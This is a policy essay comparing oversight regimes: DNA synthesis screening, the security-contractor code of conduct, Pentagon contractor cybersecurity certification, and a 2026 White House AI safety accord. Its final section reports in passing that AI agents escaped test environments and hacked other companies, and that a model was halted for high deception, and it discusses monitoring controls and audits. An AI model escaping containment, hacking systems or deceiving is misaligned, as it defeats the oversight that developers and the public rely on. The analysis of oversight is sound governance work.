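*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main changes. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the software and the suppliers. New benchtop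 machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Independent assessment therefore replaces self-declaration, at least on paper. Testing should raise p, the chance in the compliance formula that someone finds a breach. The penalties for buyers are also heavier. A violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, as it can under the NIH Guidelines. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what it loses to fraud, so the penalty can exceed the grant itself, unlike under an ordinary funding condition.

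It is unclear whether NIH and other funders will use these powers. The five-year ban is so harsh that an agency may hesitate to impose it on a large university because one laboratory bought from the wrong company. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was not sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Without the testing, the certificate will give little more assurance than the old declaration.

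In the same article, Gronvall notes that the policy does not require anyone to replace benchtop machines already in use. She also thinks screening is only one of many safeguards and would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals. Epstein and colleagues report that some researchers go further and regard screening rules as largely for show, because institutions that receive NIH money already oversee their laboratories. That oversight does not cover buyers outside such institutions.

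### Buyers without public money

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The new policy does not bind the laboratories doing this work, or companies and individuals who pay for their own DNA. It encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this.

Existing law narrows the gap by forbidding anyone to supply certain regulated sequences to people without authorisation, whoever pays. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that every American seller therefore has to do some screening to comply.

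Spillover from funded customers should cover another part. A company that has bought verified software for its university customers can run private orders through it at little extra cost. It may still be tempted to skip the expensive step of having an expert follow up a match, and NTI notes that nothing requires such a company to screen its private customers. There is no spillover to sellers that have only private customers. These sellers also have the most to gain if careful rivals turn business away, and a person with bad intentions would look for such a seller. A rule that covers most of the market may therefore prevent far less than half of the harm.

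This is why many of the companies are asking for a law. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and customers. Large synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of this kind. In June 2026, GEN published an open letter calling for mandatory screening, signed by life scientists, security experts and former White House officials. The companies' motives are partly commercial, since a law would impose the same costs on rivals that now undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench the largest firms, which can best afford to comply.

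The House has a similar bill, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aims to have the result enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills do not carry over, so the sponsors would have to introduce the text again. The European Union may pass a law first. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would require every seller in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

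## The code of conduct for private security companies

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad while escorting a US embassy convoy. They killed 17 Iraqi civilians and wounded 20. The State Department had hired Blackwater to protect diplomats, so public money paid for the guards.

Iraqi courts could not try the guards because Paul Bremer, who ran the American-led occupation authority, had signed an order in June 2004 that exempted contractors from Iraqi law for work under their contracts. American courts eventually convicted five of the guards, one of murder, but the first jury verdicts came only in 2014, and President Trump pardoned four of the five in 2020. By one estimate, the Pentagon alone had at least 100,000 contractors in Iraq at the end of 2006, ten times as many as in the 1991 Gulf War.

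Market pressure did little to drive out careless firms. Buzatu argues in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* that a client may never hear how a firm behaved elsewhere, and that clients do not agree on what counts as good behaviour. A contract also obliges the guards to protect the client, not bystanders, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules can move its headquarters to another. Buzatu adds that some of the loudest calls for regulation came from the companies themselves, whose reputations had suffered from the scandals.

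### One text for states and another for companies

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had begun work on the problem in early 2006, before Nisour Square. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* recounts that four intergovernmental meetings followed. On 17 September 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document. It restates what international law already requires of states that deal with private military and security companies in armed conflict, then recommends good practices such as licensing and supervising the companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive* counts 27 obligations and 73 good practices. The document creates no new law, and ICRC's *The Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies* describes it as not legally binding.

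Companies could not sign the Montreux Document, so Switzerland sponsored a second text for them, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. Companies, governments and civil society groups worked on it from January 2009 to November 2010. Buzatu led the work for DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises on control of armies and police. At the launch, 58 companies signed the code.

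The Code limits when guards may use force, and allows firearms essentially only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It forbids torture and human trafficking, and requires companies to vet and train their staff, report incidents and let outsiders file grievances. The oversight body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), has since amended the text, but its *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2024) still opens with companies endorsing the principles of the Montreux Document.

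### Civil society as a third author

ICoCA, a non-profit association under Swiss law, began work in September 2013. Its members are governments, companies and civil society organisations, and it calls these three groups pillars. Each pillar holds four of the 12 seats on the board. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* require at least two-thirds of the members present in each pillar to vote for any change to the Code.

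In late 2025 ICoCA had eight government members and 60 civil society members. If all of them voted, either three governments or 21 civil society groups could block a change that every company wanted. The World Anti-Doping Agency divides its votes equally between governments and sport, and civil society has no such veto there. Control over amendments is therefore more widely shared for the security code than for the anti-doping code.

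Civil society members, the third group, also bring knowledge that buyers and companies lack. They come from 25 countries, including many where guards work, and people who fear a security company may talk to a local human rights group before they would write to ICoCA in Geneva. In 2025 ICoCA and its partners began a project, partly funded by the European Union, to train groups in six countries, including Iraq, Nigeria and Colombia, to document abuses. The first course, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had 20 participants from ten organisations.

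### Certificates, monitoring and complaints

A company can join ICoCA as an affiliate, a transitional member or a certified member. All three commit to the Code, and certified members have also passed an outside audit. According to ICoCA's *Certification*, an accepted certification body first audits the company against ISO 18788 or the American standard PSC.1 for work on land, or ISO 28007 for armed guards on ships. ICoCA then makes its own assessment and continues to monitor the company through regular reports, self-assessments and complaints.

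These standards cover management systems, so an auditor checks mainly whether the company has sound procedures for vetting, training and reporting, and whether it follows them. As with American hospitals and their accreditors, the company chooses and pays its auditor. A certificate may also cover only part of a company's work. The one that the auditing firm Intertek (2024) issued to GardaWorld Federal Services, first granted in May 2015, covers the company's work for the State Department's protection programme but not its work for other clients. The State Department contract therefore probably prompted the audit.

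ICoCA relies heavily on companies' own reports and on complaints, and it rarely visits the places where guards work. It carried out what it calls its first field-based review in December 2024, 11 years after its founding, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company holds the security contract. UN human rights experts had written about alleged abuses at the mine that April. ICoCA's team spoke to guards, managers, police, local groups and residents, and found no credible evidence against the company. The review may well have been fair to the company, but it did not investigate the Tanzanian police, whom most of the allegations of violence at North Mara have concerned.

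ICoCA can suspend a member or, at most, expel it, but it cannot fine a company or stop its contracts. For this reason, Krahmann (2014), in *The UN Guidelines on the Use of Armed Guards*, doubted that buyers gained much by requiring membership. The objection is strongest where a company's clients do not care about membership. Where a government will hire only members, an expelled company loses that government's business.

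### What the buyers require

The State Department is the buyer with the most money at stake. In 2013 it announced that it expected to require bidders for its next round of diplomatic protection contracts to belong to the association, provided that the association went ahead and enough companies joined. The announcement gave companies a reason to join a body that had barely started work.

The wording appears in the tender for the following round, the U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)*, dated 29 May 2020. A winning company must be able to produce a letter from ICoCA "within 60 days after contract award and before any performance on a task order" confirming that it is "a member or transitional member in good standing". This is a flow-down term, so subcontractors that provide security must be members too. The contracts can run for ten years and are worth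 up to $15 billion combined.

The membership condition applies after the award, so a company can bid without being a member. Transitional members, which have not yet completed certification, also meet the condition. The company must also comply with PSC.1, but the tender requires only a written self-declaration of compliance.

According to an ICoCA case study, the requirement had a considerable effect, and four earlier contractors, including DynCorp, did not get new contracts because they were not certified members or affiliates. But the study also reports that the department hired Acuity and Sallyport for 2016 to 2021 when they were not members either, so price, performance or something else probably contributed to the four losses. There is better evidence that the requirement led companies to join, because the next contracts began in December 2021 and Acuity and Sallyport have been certified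 since 2022.

The Pentagon was less strict. In 2014 it told ICoCA's members that, when choosing contractors, it would treat membership as an indicator that a company followed the Code. This is closer to a preference for members than to a requirement that contractors join.

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), in force since 1 September 2015, requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to become signatories to the Code, whoever their clients are. The authorities must ban the activities of a company that does not comply with the Code, and defying a ban can bring up to a year in prison. Federal offices that hire guards abroad must also check that a company's good reputation rests on both "adherence to the Code of Conduct" and compliance with it.

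The Act names the edition of 9 November 2010, much as Medicare names one edition of the fire safety code, but the responsible Swiss department can apply later amendments itself. Under the Swiss Confederation's ordinance *on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), a company that ICoCA excludes must notify the foreign ministry at once and explain why. Unless there is a fundamental obstacle, the ministry then tells the company to take the steps needed to rejoin.

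The Act also has an exception that other buyers in dangerous places may need. If no company in the area has properly trained guards and the job cannot wait, a federal office can hire a company that does not meet the standard for up to six months, but the contract must set out how the company will reach it.

The United Nations wrote the Code into its rules in November 2012, before ICoCA existed. Its guidelines on armed guards required a bidder to be a "member company" to the Code, which at the time could only mean a company that had signed it. Krahmann found that the UN's model contract made this even less clear, because it required a company to comply with the Code but not to sign it. The current version of the UN's *Armed Private Security Companies* (2012), in effect since 1 October 2023, still excludes bidders that do not meet the mandatory requirements in the guidelines. The Code has a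 minor place in the policy itself, which states that a company's weapons manual "should" be consistent with the Code but "must" be at least as strict as the UN's own manual.

Krahmann notes that most of the guards the UN hires from private companies are unarmed and that these rules do not cover them. Krahmann also advised the UN to specify its own training requirements rather than rely on membership, because the Code was imprecise and added little to existing law. The advice has merit for the UN, which can inspect its contractors every month. A small embassy or charity lacks the staff to do this, so a shared certificate is probably better than nothing.

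Britain has the least explicit position of the four. It is a member of ICoCA, holds a board seat and helps fund it, but does not appear to have published a contract requirement as specific as the State Department's.

### More members, and little evidence on conduct

Signing the Code was easy, and 708 companies did so before ICoCA took over. By 2014 only 133 had joined the association. In October 2025 it had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates (ICoCA, 2025), so fewer than half of the 177 companies had passed the audit. ICoCA reports growth of nearly 18 percent a year since 2022, which implies about 110 companies in that year, fewer than in 2014. ICoCA approved a certification procedure only in July 2015, and some early members probably left once they had to seek certification.

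More ICoCA member companies operate in Iraq than in any other country, and most of the larger security firms there are now members. This fits the idea that contracts drive membership, since foreign governments have bought a great deal of protection in Iraq. Governments have been slower to join. The United States, Britain, Switzerland and five others were members in 2025, and Belize and Panama have joined since, according to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026).

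In the year to October 2025, ICoCA received nine complaints about security companies, had seven active concerns about compliance and expelled no members. It rejected nine more complaints because they were about other kinds of organisation. Nine complaints is few for 177 companies working in 106 countries and territories. This could mean that members behave well, or equally that people mistreated by guards do not know ICoCA exists or do not expect it to help them.

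A State Department contractor could lose a lot by breaching the Code, but it seems unlikely to be caught. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in profit from State Department work, and proper vetting and training cost it $1 million. Skimping on them is profitable if the chance of being caught and expelled is below one in ten, and ICoCA's published figures do not show that the chance is higher. The department's own supervision may be a stronger deterrent.

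No one knows whether guards now injure fewer people. No public register records how often each company's guards fire their weapons or whom they hurt, so researchers cannot compare member companies with others, or the years before the Code with the years after. Krahmann studied the rules, Buzatu helped draft the Code, and ICoCA's review at North Mara covered only one site.

Even with a register, it would be hard to isolate the Code's effect. After the scandals in Iraq, the State Department also began sending its own agents to supervise contractors, and it now requires 164 hours of approved training before a guard is deployed. If embassy guards behave better than they did in 2007, these direct controls may be the main reason.

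### Companies with other clients

A few governments can influence the security industry because they are the main customers for armed protection in war zones, but they matter much less to the industry as a whole. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Implementation of the Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad* puts the world market in 2020 at about 120 billion Swiss francs. The State Department's programme, at no more than $1.5 billion a year on average, would be little more than 1 percent of that.

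Some private buyers also put pressure on security companies to follow the code. ICoCA (2020) listed the football federation FIFA, the shipping company Maersk and the manufacturer GE among the organisations using its scheme. Multinational companies may also want certified guards because a new EU law requires large firms to check for human rights abuses in their supply chains.

None of this affects a company whose clients do not ask about the Code. The Russian group Wagner, whose fighters worked for the governments of Mali and the Central African Republic and were accused of killing civilians in both countries, never joined. It did not need American, Swiss or UN contracts, and the Russian government was unlikely to insist that it join. The Code also deals mainly with guarding, while Wagner fought as well. In April 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for an effective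 international framework for the industry, in a speech republished in *High Commissioner Türk* (Isenberg, 2026).

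## Cybersecurity rules for defence contractors

American defence contractors spent years declaring that they followed a government cybersecurity standard, and government assessors then checked some of them. Their compliance is therefore better documented than that of private security companies, whose code violations nobody counts. The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them keep drawings or technical data on their own computers, which may be easier for foreign hackers to break into than the Pentagon's.

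### A government standard and a promise to follow it

In November 2010 President Obama ordered federal agencies to adopt one system for information that is sensitive but not secret, now called controlled unclassified information. Agencies had been using more than 100 markings for it. NIST later wrote a standard, Special Publication 800-171, for protecting this information on the computers of companies and universities. Its 110 requirements include checking users' identity in more than one way when they log in, and finding and fixing weaknesses in the network.

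A clause in US defence contracts requires contractors and subcontractors that handle controlled unclassified information to meet all 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. They had until the end of 2017 to comply.

NIST takes public comments on its standards but can amend them without industry's consent, so they are not fully a joint safety code. Industry had more influence later, when the Pentagon decided how to check compliance.

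At first the Pentagon mostly relied on companies' own assurances. A company represented that it met the standard by submitting a bid, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A company that fell short had to write a plan for closing the gaps, but the standard set no deadline for finishing the work.

### What the checks found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out, mostly because they held no controlled unclassified information or kept it on government systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies, including weak passwords and poorly protected storage devices. Because this sample was small and not random,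 it does not give a reliable rate of deficiencies for the industry. The audit is better evidence about the Pentagon, whose contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, the Pentagon's own team of assessors, examined 220 contractors over three years. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reports that three-quarters of them failed to meet the standard and had to agree to fix their weaknesses. The team does not choose contractors at random, but favours critical programmes and includes the largest contractors, which can afford security staff, so small firms may well have done worse.

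David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in 2022 that only about 1 percent of contractors used the free security services the Pentagon offered, according to Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022). He thought companies feared what the Pentagon would find on their networks and worried that the findings might leak.

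Since November 2020 contractors have also had to file a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, down to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put its score at −142, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023.

Average scores have improved since then, if companies' own accounts are right. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in yearly surveys commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, the mean self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024 and +51 in 2026. But the share of contractors highly confident in their compliance fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2026, probably because companies preparing for an outside inspection read the requirements more carefully and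 found out how much was missing.

These surveys may not be fully reliable. CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* reports that 30 percent of contractors in 2025 had been through a medium or high assessment, the two kinds done by government staff. But the Pentagon's assessors had assessed only 357 companies by October 2024. Either the sample was unusual or many respondents misunderstood the question. MeriTalk reported another survey in which 96 percent of contractors were confident that their score would survive a review, but only 60 percent had a current score on file.

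MeriTalk reports that in an August 2026 survey, 63 percent of contractors that had hired an outside assessor said they had passed at the first attempt, compared with a quarter of the companies in the government's earlier checks. The comparison overstates the benefit of outside assessment, because companies can wait until they are ready before booking one, and almost all of these contractors had also paid for expert help. However, getting companies to prepare is much of the purpose of announcing an inspection.

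### Certification in three levels

In 2019 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security instead of relying on trust. For most companies, it adds almost no security requirements and mainly tests whether they meet the ones they had already accepted. McKeown gave the company estimates below in 2021.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks | Companies |
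|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not public | 15 | The company itself, every year | 140,000 |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, for more sensitive work, a private assessor, every three years | 80,000, about half needing an assessor |
| 3 | Information tied to the most critical programmes | 134 | A private assessor for the first 110, then government assessors, every three years | 500 |

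Companies at every level must affirm each year that they still comply. A company must hold at least the required level to be eligible for a contract. At Level 2, a company can get a conditional pass with at least 88 points, 80 percent of the maximum score, if the rules allow it to postpone the requirements it missed. It then has 180 days to meet them and undergo a second check, or the pass expires.

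The Cyber AB, a non-profit body, authorises the private assessors at no charge to the Pentagon. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, as hospitals do their accreditors. README reports that some companies hoping to become assessors had funded the body that would authorise them. The Pentagon's Inspector General later examined 11 assessors and found that two had received authorisation without signing the required code of conduct (Shaw, 2026, *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*).

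### How industry narrowed and delayed the scheme

The first version, published in September 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessment of most contractors. It drew about 750 public comments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry, objected most strongly to the cost of assessment. Frank Kendall, a consultant who later became Air Force Secretary, called on the Pentagon to cancel it.

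The Pentagon began reviewing the programme in March 2021 and announced a three-level version that November. It estimated that about 40,500 of 220,000 companies, or 18 percent, would now need outside assessment. The Pentagon took three more years to issue the final programme rule and another year to write it into contracts.

Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, six years after the announcement, and mostly required companies to assess themselves. Phase 2 would have made private certification a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended it and set up a task force to reform the programme, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports.

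Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving small firms away from defence work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Estimates of those costs vary widely. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs up to $593,800 per firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

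Lattie's quote covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass. The Pentagon left the cost of meeting the 110 requirements out of its estimate because contractors had been obliged to meet them since 2017. A company whose earlier declarations were accurate would need few repairs. Part of what industry presents as the cost of certification is therefore the cost of meeting requirements that already applied.

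Small firms still have to cover the cost. A certificate lasts three years, so $200,000 works out to about $67,000 a year. A firm that earns less profit than that from defence work would do better to give it up, and the Pentagon would lose a supplier.

There were also too few assessment firms. The Cyber AB had authorised 92 by December 2025 and 103 by May 2026. The 2024 rule forecast 4,452 private assessments in the programme's fourth year, or about 43 for each of those 103 firms. If all 40,500 companies needed a new certificate every three years, each firm would have to do about 130 assessments a year, or one every two working days. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes an industry executive's estimate that only 1 percent of the companies that need Level 2 certification have it.

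GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials replied that they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose, and four months later the Pentagon in effect waived Phase 2 for everyone.

### After the suspension

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry for advice, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). On 3 September the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove private certification from their requirements. The 110 security requirements, the self-assessments and inspections by government assessors remain. Those assessors visited about 70 companies a year up to 2024. At that rate, they would need more than 1,000 years to visit the 80,000 companies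 that hold sensitive information.

The Pentagon asked industry, among other things, how to make better use of self-attestation, according to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy. The Cyber AB answered that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record before 2022 supports its claim, at least when the alternative is declarations that nobody tests. As with England's maternity units, random government visits would be a cheaper compromise, in this case to a few hundred companies a year.

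Most contractors seem to be continuing with certification despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which 78 percent of respondents were certified or still working towards it. Only 23 percent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin sells certification, so its respondents may be keener on it than most contractors. But prime contractors have their own reason to maintain these demands, because they can be liable for what they tell the government about their suppliers.

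The cheapest reform may be to mark less information as sensitive. Witnesses at the November hearing said unclear markings lead companies to secure whole sets of documents, and all the systems that hold them, when only a small part needs protection. Lattie said the task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. The Inspector General had criticised the Pentagon's marking of documents seven years earlier.

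### The False Claims Act

With outside certification suspended, a company that overstates its security mainly risks liability under the False Claims Act. As under the DNA purchasing rule, a company that knowingly makes a false claim owes a penalty for each claim and risks triple damages. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth, so managers cannot protect themselves by choosing not to check. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

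The Justice Department began a campaign against false cybersecurity claims in 2021. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements so far and reports that insiders started 11 of them. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 over failures that included failing to correct its cybersecurity score. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

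The largest settlement came in November 2026, when ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged they had claimed payment for almost seven years while knowing they did not meet the rules. Consultants had told ILC that dozens of controls were missing, which would have meant a score of −59. Half of the $13 million was restitution, so the companies paid double the agreed loss instead of triple. ILC's former director of security, who reported the problem internally before suing, will receive $2.35 million.

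*Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC settled without admitting liability and that its parent company said it had already resolved the problems. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege a data breach. The allegation that the company had taken money on a promise it was not keeping was enough to bring the case.

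The settlements are large, but few companies pay them. Ten of the 17 concerned the defence clause and NIST's standard. In the government's early checks, three-quarters of companies fell short. If the same share of the 80,000 companies with sensitive information did, then 60,000 fell short, and about one in 6,000 of them has settled in five years. Even if every settlement were $13 million, the expected loss per company would be about $2,200, far less than the cost of compliance. This average is crude, because many of the 60,000 may have made honest mistakes, and the risk is much higher for a large company that has ignored its security director's warnings.

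The lawyer Robert Metzger, who has advised the Pentagon on supply-chain security, told README that paying whistleblowers has harmful side effects and that the Act is a poor tool for enforcing cybersecurity. It works only after the government has paid, when the data may already be lost. It can also make a careful company nervous about signing any declaration. But insiders see things that an assessor who comes every three years would miss, and the government pays them only if it recovers money.

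### The Escobar test

A false statement leads to liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this test in 2016 in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licences and supervision. Her parents sued because the clinic had billed Medicaid without disclosing this.

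The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the services but hides the breach of an important rule. It called the materiality test "demanding". Labelling a rule a condition of payment in a contract does not settle whether the rule is material. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing that the company has broken the rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule was not material.

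Defence contractors can argue that their failures to comply did not affect the government's decisions, because the Pentagon has known for years that most of them fall short and has kept paying. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, made this argument when its former head of cybersecurity sued. In 2019 a federal judge let the case continue, reasoning that even if the government never expected full compliance, the extent of a company's shortfall could still have influenced its decisions. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, after the trial had begun but before a jury decided the question.

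Officials' general knowledge that an industry falls short is weaker evidence that a rule does not matter to them than knowledge about one company. But one allegation in ILC's case was that ILC Astrospace could not lawfully win defence contracts because it had never filed a score, which a contracting officer could have discovered by checking the Pentagon's own database. The more often officials overlook such gaps, the easier it becomes for the next defendant to argue that the rule does not matter to them.

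The suspension of Phase 2 probably does not excuse past false statements, since the underlying duties never lapsed. But defendants will presumably cite it as a sign that the Pentagon gives compliance little weight. Agencies are already drafting policies with the materiality test in mind. Tillipman describes an Energy Department policy that calls compliance with its AI principles "material" to payment. After *Escobar*, that wording helps to prove materiality only if the department also acts on breaches.

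### FedRAMP

Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor tests a cloud service against a common set of security controls before a federal agency decides whether to authorise its use. Other agencies can reuse the results. The 2011 guidance that set up the programme became binding in practice long before the law of December 2022, because few agencies would risk buying an unauthorised service.

FedRAMP checks a few hundred services, whose providers can each spread the cost over many customers. CMMC has to reach tens of thousands of companies, many with a single defence contract and a handful of staff. This difference probably explains much of why FedRAMP could require outside assessment and CMMC could not.

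A contractor that stores sensitive defence information in the cloud must use a service that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" level or an equivalent. The ILC case included an allegation that the company had not ensured this, and its former security director said it used ordinary Office 365 for email instead of the government version.

In 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors but let it decide how to check compliance. A memorandum was therefore enough to suspend private certification four months before it was due to start.

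## Safety codes that governments and AI developers have agreed so far

President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its name uses the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

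Over the summer, AI agents escaped from closed test environments and hacked into other companies. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development until safeguards caught up. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* recounts that he also wanted rules requiring every American frontier AI developer to accept outside audits. Trump had ruled out federal regulation, so the companies signed a pledge instead.

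### Four layers of control

The accord lists four "layers of controls and audits", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

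If a model under test reaches the internet through a gap in its test environment, the controls should record the escape, and the internal team should find out why the controls did not prevent it. The auditor should check whether the company keeps such records and acts on them. The directors should hear about the escape even if managers would rather release the model on time. That last step matters because warnings inside a company do not always reach its directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

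Trump called the accord "morally binding". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, examines its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin is slightly too harsh, since the closing lines also state that the companies "are committed to doing this", though without defining what would count as doing it.

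The text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". The National Law Review notes that it also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as American hospitals do. Sanger (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The published wording is weaker and refers only to a partnership with an auditor or evaluator.

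The government and the companies both signed the accord, but only the companies make commitments in it. It contains too few rules to work as a joint safety code yet. The missing rules would have to come from the companies' regular meetings, in which the accord gives the government no explicit vote.

Supporters regard the lack of detail as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord's flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their auditors. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have working controls and outside tests might stay useful for longer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

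Companies sometimes restrain themselves when the law doesn't require it. In the same week, OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of deception. This is evidence for self-regulation, but OpenAI decided for itself how much deception was too much, and another company could set a different limit.

### Dates for the promises

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House published some. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. For some of them, it would be much easier than for others for an outsider to tell whether a company had complied.

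| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Possibly nothing, because the standards are internal |
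| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Only what the company discloses |

The January standards matter most because an auditor needs something to audit against. Each company apparently sets its own minimum, so six audits could apply six different standards. According to the White House statement quoted by the broadcaster CNA (2026), the companies "committed to having in place" the minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish or report, so a company could hire one on 31 December and keep the promise without an audit ever taking place.

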